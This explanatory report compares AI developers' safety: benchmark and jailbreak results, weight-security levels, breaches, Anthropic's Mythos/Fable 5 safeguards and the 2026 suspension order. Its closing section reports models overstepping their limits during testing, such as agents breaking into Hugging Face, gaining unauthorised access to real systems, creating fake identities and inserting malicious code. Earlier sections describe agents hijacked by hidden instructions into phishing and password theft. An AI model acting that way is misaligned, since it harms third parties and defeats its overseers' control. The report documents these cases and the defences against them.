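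Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tests more than 50 models for problems such as misinformation, bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* finds that larger models are generally safer. The exception is attacks that hide a forbidden request in a code, because a small model often can't decode the request and so can't help. A model's age and its popularity with users explain almost none of the variation in safety scores (Giskard's trend lines have R² values of 0.00 and 0.01), although Giskard describes newer models and those that users prefer as generally safer.

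### Government tests of American and Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from well-funded American companies. It tested the models, including three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords.

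DeepSeek doesn't seem to have fixed the problem since. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in nearly every test. A public jailbreak for the previous model still worked on it without changes.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did better, though its revenue was only $105 million in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the 31 public methods it tried for hijacking agents worked on the company's open-weight model. When CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

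The results on misuse were mixed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 mostly refused to help with 30 plainly malicious hacking tasks, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models.

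These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a developer's size, because the companies also differ in country and in whether they publish their weights. CAISI tested the American closed models with their outside filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters, as someone who had downloaded the weights might. That is a fair test of what a downloader would get, but Z.ai's own online service might behave differently.

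CAISI also has a political role. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI's favourable findings about Z.ai's GLM-5.2 make it less likely that it designs its tests simply to embarrass Chinese companies. The difference between Z.ai's and DeepSeek's results also suggests that protection can vary quite a lot among developers outside the richest group.

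### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for extreme risks, governance and information sharing. Only four of the 37 are sets of tests run on the models. Most of the others concern the developer's conduct, such as whether it protects whistleblowers or lets outsiders test a model before release.

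The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The numerical scores are more reliable than the published letter grades, because the report gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another.

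The table lists the scores alongside Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Index score | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1,190,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1,583,000 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 996,000 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – |
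| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | 635,000 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – |

At first sight, the scores suggest that resources help. The three developers with the most computing power have the three highest scores. The five largest developers average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64.

Meta and xAI fit the pattern less well. Meta had about 84% as much computing power as Anthropic but got half the score. xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, despite being among the five developers with the most computing power. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including children.

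Changes in the rankings since the previous edition, from winter 2025, also suggest that a company's decisions matter. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A shortage of chips probably did not cause xAI's fall.

Five companies are too few to show much either way. If the scores were unrelated to computing power, the two rankings would still agree at least this closely in 14 of the 120 possible orders, or about 12% of the time. The true order by computing power is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimates overlap. And the top three all grew out of groups that took the dangers of advanced AI seriously early on, which could explain their scores just as well as money could.

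### Test results within the index

The four sets of tests compare the models themselves. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests of harmful answers and social bias. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, gives a model 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies and measures how often it refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and fairness, among other things. The Center for AI Safety's collection includes tests of whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack it. The institute had no results for Meta's model, Muse Spark.

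| Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | TrustLLM (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
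| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well on most of these four tests, and Mistral's came last on all of them. Among the other developers, rank had little to do with size. Alibaba's model had the best result on HELM Safety, and Z.ai's had the best on AIR-Bench. Gemini, from one of the richest developers, did no better than Grok on any of the four tests.

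Some of the averages are misleading. Gemini's average score on HELM Safety seems to leave out the social bias test, on which the model scored zero. Including that test would make the average 0.70. But the test accepts only exact answers, so the zero may reflect a formatting problem rather than extreme bias.

A model can score well on AIR-Bench by refusing many requests, including harmless ones, which may also explain Z.ai's high score. One test in HELM Safety measures whether a model can refuse dangerous questions and still answer harmless ones that sound similar. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 on that test, while every other model in the table scored at least 0.75.

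xAI's models did well on one test of resistance to attacks and badly on another. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their attacks, Grok 4 was among the more resistant models, close to OpenAI's. But on the Center for AI Safety's test of attacks on agents, where lower scores are better, Grok 4.3 scored 90.1, close to DeepSeek's 90.9 and far worse than GPT-5.5's 41.5. The two tests used different versions of Grok, so the model may have become less resistant, or it may be more vulnerable to the second set of attacks.

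Refusal tests also miss many kinds of harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. A test made up of single dangerous questions could easily miss a model that gradually reinforces a user's despair over weeks of conversation. One of the index's reviewers described passing the benchmarks as no more than "basic functionality". The institute says that it probably understates the harm because it relies on tests and documented incidents.

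### How disclosure affects the scores

Companies that publish more tend to score higher in the index. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and have the five highest scores. xAI had answered in earlier editions but didn't this time. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but a careful company that says little could also get a poor grade. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

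The information-sharing grades alone don't explain the ranking. Converting the other five letter grades back into numbers and averaging them leaves the top four companies in the same order and xAI in seventh place. But reviewers also relied on companies' disclosures in those other areas. For instance, Google DeepMind and Meta used the survey to share details of their whistleblowing policies.

Large companies probably do better on disclosure because they have more staff to write reports and answer surveys. They may do worse on other indicators, because a company with hundreds of millions of users is more likely to face lawsuits and news reports about harm than one with few users, even if its model is no more dangerous in each conversation.

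The institute's campaigning also influences what it measures. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could reject the ban and still be careful with its current models. The outside experts decide the grades, which limits the institute's influence, but the institute chooses the indicators and assembles the evidence. It doesn't publish the experts' individual grades, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. A difference as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud probably means nothing.

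The index also leaves out most of what companies do to prevent theft of their model weights, because companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting them.

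## Whether money keeps the models secure

Companies disclose little about how they protect their model weights, so outsiders have to judge their security from a few public claims, known incidents and expert opinion on what good protection would require.

### What a developer has to protect

A model's weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate that someone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

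A developer also has algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make its training work better than its rivals'. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, these secrets are harder to contain than weights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

Developers also have to protect users' conversations and personal details, and the internal systems that train and run the models. An intruder who tampered with those systems could damage a model without stealing anything.

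The attackers range from opportunistic hobbyists to criminal groups and states. RAND cites testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Employees can also be a threat if they have a grudge or take a bribe, and a hacker who takes over an employee's computer can do much of what the employee can. Developers now also have to treat their own models as possible insider threats, because some models have acted beyond their instructions.

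### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, standard security products, basic staff training |
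| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval from several people for access to weights, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
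| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Layers of security matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing during an attack, two would fail together 1% of the time and four 0.01% of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a trusted employee might be able to get past several at once.

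RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. The measures for the higher levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

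### Where the largest developers stand

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Their case that these models were safe to offer therefore depended partly on preventing theft of the models' weights. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examined each company's security claims.

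| Developer | Its claim in 2025 | The blog's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but the claim leaves out many insiders |
| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Names no attackers; probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Has reached SL2 | Believable, but too weak for its models |
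| xAI | Can stop a motivated attacker who isn't backed by a state | Very implausible, and xAI gave no evidence |

The assessments are one critic's judgement, based on public documents, and the critic calls the estimate for OpenAI a guess. Still, they show that three of the four companies had given outsiders little reason to believe they could stop a criminal syndicate. Google DeepMind, despite its huge budget, claimed only the second of RAND's five security levels.

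*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay in the Attack Surface AI newsletter, gives a more favourable estimate. It puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which it describes as too low for their most dangerous internal models. It doesn't assess each company separately.

By Anthropic's own description, even SL3 may overstate its security. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it designed its stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, to stop most criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop state hackers who target the company with new methods, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 requires protection against disgruntled employees as well as criminals, so Anthropic doesn't claim to meet all of it.

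The blog post adds that Anthropic excluded these insiders from its standard just before it had to meet that standard. If many employees could steal the weights, many outsiders could too, by hacking one of those employees. However, Anthropic has some protections that RAND reserves for SL4, such as allowing only approved software on staff computers.

Anthropic repeated the exclusions in August and said that no frontier developer could yet stop the most capable states, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. The company isn't well placed to know its rivals' defences in detail, but it has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

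### What a bigger budget buys

A large developer can pay for people and equipment that a small one can't. At SL4, RAND expects a security team that can find previously unknown software flaws and has experience dealing with intelligence agencies. It also expects special hardware wherever outside systems connect to the weights, which may mean changing how data centres are set up. A company that commissions its own data centres can ask for this, but one that rents a few hundred chips usually has to accept what the cloud provider offers.

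Large companies also have the money to slow product development while they improve security. In early April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses" and made security a company-wide priority, ahead of research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. It also cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

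If each of those 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year, three months of their work would have cost about $19 million, not counting the cost of delayed products. That would be about 18% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Many small developers don't have 150 engineers to reassign.

Money matters much less at the lower security levels. RAND notes that any organisation gets a lot of protection just by using a modern cloud provider, and that at SL1 buying standard security products is safer than inventing new ones. A small developer that follows ordinary good practice could therefore be more secure than a rich one that neglects it.

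Even the richest companies can't simply buy the security required by SL5, RAND's highest level. SL5 calls for extreme isolation of the weights, but a company has to connect its models to the internet to sell access to them. RAND says more research is needed to reconcile isolation with internet access. Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, later called in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national effort to reach SL5.

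### What size makes harder

Growth also gives thieves more ways to steal a model's weights. Anthropic warned in its August report that new computing capacity comes from many providers, some with less mature security than others. Each place that runs a model needs access to its weights, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves can get around an otherwise strong defence. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

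More employees and suppliers also bring more risk. If each person with access to the weights had a 0.1% chance each year of stealing them or letting someone else do so, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 3% with 30 such people (1 − 0.999³⁰) and about 63% with 1,000. Some of RAND's experts thought a company would have to limit access to a few dozen people at most to secure its weights. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

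A large company can employ thousands of people and still give only a few of them access to a model's weights. RAND also recommends software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy its weights. These measures can remove much of the security disadvantage of a large staff, but they protect algorithmic secrets less well, because researchers need to know those secrets to do their jobs.

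A model's size can help its defenders, because frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them slow and easier to notice. If a developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs more than two days to copy a two-terabyte model. Size doesn't protect training methods in the same way, since a stolen method may fit in a few pages of notes.

### Why better defences may not mean fewer thefts

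The largest developers also have the models most worth stealing. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off legitimate ways of getting a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully or making its models' answers less useful for training a copy.

Suppose an attempt to steal a small developer's model has a 10% chance of success, and the model is worth $20 million to the thief. Ignoring the risk of punishment, the thief would pay up to $2 million for an attempt. If a large developer cuts the chance to 1% but has a model worth $2 billion, the thief would pay up to $20 million. The bigger budget could also buy an attack with a higher chance of success.

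The number of attempts matters too. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the small developer faces two theft attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, it has a 19% chance of losing its weights that year. If the large developer faces 50 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, its risk is about 40%. Its defences still help a lot, because with the small developer's defences the risk would be over 99%. But someone who counted only successful thefts might conclude that the large developer was careless.

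These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. Real attempts also aren't independent, since defenders can learn from a failed attack and attackers can reuse a successful one. Many smaller developers publish their weights, which leaves only users' data, secret methods and unreleased models to steal. A comparison of weight thefts at large and small developers would have to leave out published models.

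### Breaches and leaks

RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a much smaller French company, confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4's performance. Both a large company and a small one have therefore lost control of their weights.

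In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company that outsiders were using its models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had taken weights or customer data. The essay in Attack Surface AI also describes unauthorised users reaching Mythos Preview through a contractor's access that month, possibly in the same incident.

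Anthropic had already revealed the model by accident in March 2026, when a configuration mistake made draft documents public. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reports that the drafts described Mythos as the company's most capable model yet and warned of its hacking abilities. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and moved its announcement forward to April 7, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Later in March the company mistakenly exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. The security drive began within weeks of these leaks, though Anthropic attributes it to more capable models, its growing use of AI agents and the rapid addition of new infrastructure.

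OpenAI has lost secrets too. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

Large and small developers have both exposed users' conversations. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. That August, Forbes reported that xAI, which had far more computing power than most developers, had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of conversations with Grok.

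None of these incidents from 2025 and 2026 is known to have exposed a model's weights. Several came from ordinary mistakes or suppliers rather than skilled hacking. Rich companies can afford to prevent such mistakes, but they also have more systems and contractors to watch.

The list can't show whether large developers suffer more breaches than small ones. Anthropic appears in it so often partly because it publishes long reports about its own failures, and journalists pay more attention to famous companies. A little-known developer could lose much more without anyone noticing. Even at well-known companies, the most serious thefts may stay hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew about from the best-resourced states had never become public.

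### The evidence companies offer

Anthropic's February report supports its security claim by listing ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights, and a requirement that staff with special privileges log in again every hour. A thief who stole a password would also need an approved device and, for sensitive operations, an approved network.

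The list describes what the controls are for, but not how often they fail or how many systems they cover. In the August report, Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of the ten controls and didn't say which six. This is reasonable because a public list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it also means readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or serious.

Plans for future security are even less specific. OpenAI accepts that a model with the most dangerous abilities needs extra protection during development, even if the company never releases it. The essay in Attack Surface AI criticises OpenAI's framework for giving few details of that protection. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects to find ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, but has yet to complete them.

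Spending figures wouldn't show whether a company's models are secure, even if companies published them. RAND says that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A company could spend heavily on guarding its data centres and still lose control of a model through a contractor.

### How inspectors could check

Inspectors could examine details that a company can't safely publish. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), looked at seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. It used these rules to design three systems for checking AI developers, with voluntary cooperation as a fourth option.

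| Approach | Who takes part | Who checks, and how | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government security standards | All developers of high-risk models | A regulator, through inspections, required reports and test attacks | Highest cost to companies |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Accredited outside auditors, plus regular scans and incident reports | Misses developers that avoid government work |
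| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside auditors, plus regular scans and incident reports | Weak pressure to join, and possibly weak standards |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Developers that volunteer | No common system | Uneven security across the industry |

Mitch and colleagues think only the first approach would likely set and enforce standards strong enough to stop states. Its inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and compare a company's written security plan with what people actually do. They could find out, for instance, whether a rule requiring a second approval has exceptions, or whether old copies of the weights still exist. However, an inspection shows only the conditions at the time, and staff can prepare for it.

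Incident reports would show what happens between visits. Companies would have to report a serious breach within 72 hours of discovering it. They would report smaller incidents every quarter, including how long they took to detect and respond to them. The two times can differ a lot. In the contractor case, Anthropic responded within 90 minutes of the tip, but the unauthorised access had been possible for several weeks. If every developer reported both figures, a regulator could begin to compare large companies with small ones, though the regulator would still miss any breach that a company hadn't noticed.

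Penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in, can find weaknesses the company hasn't noticed. Mitch and colleagues suggest using government teams that already test defence contractors. If the testers reach the weights, they have shown that a thief could too. If they fail, that is some evidence of good security, but a hostile state might have more time, better tools or a bribed employee.

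Whistleblowers could reveal what a company hides, such as a falsified report or a documented control that was never implemented. Mitch and colleagues propose letting employees report confidentially to the regulator, protecting them from retaliation and using their reports to start inspections. This works only if employees know about the problem and trust the protection.

These checks would cost small developers proportionately more. Many firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, already say that security rules keep them out of American defence work. To limit the burden, Mitch and colleagues would reserve the strictest checks for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, let those below 10²³ certify themselves, and cap fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. They also note that the US government offers small defence contractors free advice and training when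 it can't relax its rules for them.

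## Whether protection keeps pace with the risks of the strongest models

Even if a developer's model weights never leak, it still has to prevent the model from doing harm in ordinary use, and that gets harder as the model improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model could help with 10% of harmful tasks and its safeguards stop half of those, so people get help with 5%. A strong model could help with 80%, and its safeguards stop 90% of those, which leaves 8%. The strong model is more dangerous despite having much better safeguards.

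If c is the share of harmful tasks that a model could help with, and s is the share of those that its safeguards stop, the share that gets through is

c × (1 − s)

Small changes in s can change which model is safer. The two models are equally dangerous if the strong one's safeguards stop 93.75% of the tasks it could help with. If they stop 95%, 4% of all tasks get through and the strong model is safer, but if they stop 85%, 12% get through and it is more dangerous. Whenever c doubles, the share that the safeguards miss must halve to keep the danger the same.

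This treats all tasks as equally harmful, but a strong model can probably help with worse ones. If its average task did three times as much harm as the weak model's, its safeguards would have to stop about 97.9% of tasks to reduce its total harm to the weak model's level.

Similarly, if a model misbehaves on its own half as often as its predecessor but succeeds four times as often when it does, it is twice as dangerous.

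### How big a jump Mythos Preview was

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger.

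Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and exploiting it to make the software do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index that mainly measures exploitation. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

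*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports AISI's own tests, also describes the model as a step up. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview, but several of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantage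 in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and identifies more accurately which flaws matter.

The sceptics were therefore partly right about finding flaws, but Anthropic had good reason to worry about exploitation.

### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic released a slightly stronger successor in two versions with the same weights. It gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of trusted partners and released Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of both versions, compares Mythos 5 without safeguards to earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model available to the public before Fable 5.

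| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that produced a working exploit for Firefox's code engine | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Stages of an attack completed on Chrome's code engine (ExploitBench) | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so these figures overstate what the models could do to an ordinary user's computer. But the tenfold difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 shows how much more Fable 5's safeguards had to prevent.

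Fable 5's hacking safeguards follow the design of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The safeguards usually pass requests they detect as risky to Opus 4.8. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

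Anthropic then used an automated attacker to try to get its models to complete a set of harmful hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Here, unlike in the invented example, the stronger model's better safeguards more than made up for its greater ability.

However, Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.7 could usually do. This made it easier to tell whether a model failed because of its safeguards or because it lacked the skill, but the results are weaker evidence about attacks that only a model like Mythos 5 could carry out. People refused by Fable 5 could also use Opus 4.8, which still helped with more than half of the tasks, so Fable 5's safeguards mattered most for the harm that its extra ability made possible.

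Outside testers also found the safeguards hard to break. In a public competition on Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, though two attacks worked on single tasks. Participants couldn't automate their attacks as fully as a determined criminal might. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

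AISI made more progress. Within a few hours its testers got answers to individual questions about hacking. After about two more days they sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that these times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models, because its testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

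### The suspension order

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

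Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the Amazon technique added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government hasn't published its reasoning, so outsiders have heard mainly Anthropic's side.

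The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both versions four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, especially regarding foreign users.

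Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft considers four things:

- how much more an attacker can do than with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for
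- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A universal jailbreak that enabled attacks only Mythos 5 could carry out would score high on the first two criteria.

### How the case bears on the dispute

People who think resources make models safer can point to Anthropic, which in a few weeks doubled a specialist team, paid for thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards, and trained a new classifier while its product was offline. It also had a weaker model ready to answer the requests that Fable 5 shouldn't. Few small developers could do all this. But Anthropic needed such strong safeguards only because it had also used its resources to build a model that was much better at hacking.

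The case is better evidence for treating the strongest models separately. Anthropic made both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, less than a generation apart, yet judged that one needed far stronger safeguards. The government acted within days, but because it had no agreed test for such a model, nobody outside could tell what evidence would have been enough to start or end the ban. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives also asked for rules instead of case-by-case decisions, though one start-up founder warned that companies might learn to game the tests.

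The case also supports the argument about choices. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview, then sold a model of similar ability to the public nine weeks later. Its safeguards may have improved enough to justify that, but the company was also preparing to sell shares. In September it updated both versions in response to complaints, including that the model refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests while also letting fewer dangerous ones through, so fewer refusals needn't mean weaker protection. But customers hardly ever complain about the dangerous requests a company lets through.

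That August, OpenAI similarly slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broad release but at first limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

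### The incidents of summer 2026

Jailbreaks need a person who wants to do harm, but in the summer of 2026, frontier models caused trouble that nobody had asked for. During internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The article also says Meta reported similar behaviour in its own tests.

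On July 30 Anthropic announced that models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic searched for such cases in more than 141,000 records from its security testing.

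AISI had the same kind of incident in August. It counted 19 actions it hadn't authorised, including attempts to create fake online identities and to add malicious code to a public software project. Most came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 was more likely to misbehave, because they don't account for how many tests each model took.

Fortune (2026) reported that, in response to these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. Anthropic also built a classifier that stops a test and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The company checked recent tests that used its own isolation software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach an outside system. AISI resumed most of its evaluations at the end of September.

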